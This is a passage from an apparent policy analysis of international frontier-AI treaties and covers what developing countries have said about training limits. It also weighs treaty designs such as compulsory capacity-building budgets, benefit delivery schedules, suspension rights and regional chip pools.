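This gives poor countries a strong reason to want the limits to exist. It is a less convincing reason for them to accept little in return for joining, since they would get most of the protection even if they stayed out. They can also argue for more under "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle the G77 relies on in climate talks. It holds that all countries must act, but those that caused more of the problem, and can afford more, must do more. By that principle, the countries where companies build frontier AI would owe the others help with the cost of making it safe. A government that considers the danger great enough could still sensibly sign a treaty that offered no benefits beyond the limits themselves.

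### What leaders from developing countries have said about limits

The G77's statements do not settle what its members would accept. The group asks for benefits as a matter of development and does not offer restraint in exchange. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives for sharing AI's benefits: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and geopolitical aims such as winning cooperation on AI governance. The G77 appeals to the first two, while the draft treaties use benefits to win cooperation. If the group offered restraint in return for benefits, it would concede that its members have to earn help with development.

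Some individual leaders have gone further. The leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published in September. Signatories from G77 countries included President William Ruto of Kenya, President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Global Issues reported that 32 states had signed by 20 November.

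The signatories want companies to test frontier models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. Their two conditions are that stronger oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits and that countries in every region must have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.

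These conditions would cost much less to meet than most of the G77's demands. A regional testing institute needs a few dozen specialists and some rented chips. But the call also restrains its signatories less, because it sets no ceiling on training. Singapore and the Emirates, which both have national AI programmes, signed it without giving up any projects. Kenya's signature is good evidence that its government would support compulsory testing, but little evidence of whether it would accept a training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

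Mottley's summit combined safety and capacity in the same way. According to Xinhua, participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and proposed shared regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Gill had said beforehand that the risk framework under discussion was neither a treaty nor regulation. Guterres wants governments to develop it within a year, with independent oversight.

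Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping remains the closest thing to a statement of what a developing country would want in return for slowing AI down. Among researchers, Aneja and Gupta want enforceable red lines. None of these officials or researchers has said how much money, how many chips or what share of votes a developing country should get in exchange for accepting a cap on training, so a negotiator would have to ask.

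### Changes that would narrow the gap

The simplest change would be to move capacity building into the compulsory budget of the book's treaty. If members added $300 million a year for it, the United States would pay about $66 million on the UN's current scale, China about $60 million, and the smallest contributors $3,000 each. Recipients could then plan salaries several years ahead. However, the largest contributors might refuse to ratify, and the United States often pays its existing UN dues late. The climate talks show that a legal duty to pay can leave recipients short when it doesn't set an amount for each country. A compulsory budget is the better model because it sets those amounts.

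A delivery schedule would set dates for benefits, as the MIRI agreement does for limits. The treaty could, for example, promise each region a working computing centre within 18 months and postpone the rules on small national clusters until the centre opened. Scher and colleagues mention an alternative in which data centres with more than 100,000 chips register first and smaller ones follow, but they note that a staged approach gives states more chances to hide chips. The risk is smaller if the delay covers only clusters of a few hundred chips in countries with no frontier developer, though a company from elsewhere might try to use them.

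Developing countries would gain more bargaining power from a right to suspend their obligations when help failed to arrive. The ozone treaty has a mild version of this right in its procedure for members that have not received support. The objection to such a right is severe for a treaty on superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues write that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They could hardly accept a clause that lifts the training ban because a donor missed a payment. A narrower right could let a member suspend its dues and its spending on its enforcement agency while the ban stayed in place. But a country that pays $5,000 a year in dues would gain little bargaining power by withholding them.

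The proposal from Bridgetown for regional chip pools fits the MIRI texts well. Inspectors would rather watch one site with 2,000 chips than ten sites with 200 each, and ten countries sharing the pool would each get as much computing power as a small national centre provides. The hardware would cost about $80 million at the earlier price of $40,000 a chip. If the council capped world production of AI chips, it could reserve part of each year's output for such pools. The recipients' objection is that nine of the ten countries would depend on the tenth for electricity, customs clearance and continued goodwill, and that the treaty would need a rule for who uses the chips first.

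Members could also promise a share in whatever comes after the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after meeting conditions that include creating a single AI project under global monitoring. The treaty could guarantee every member a vote in that project and access to its results. Such a clause would cost the leading countries nothing at first, so it would be easier to obtain than money. But a finance minister in Lusaka should give it little weight, because the project might be decades away and the countries that built it would control the machines.
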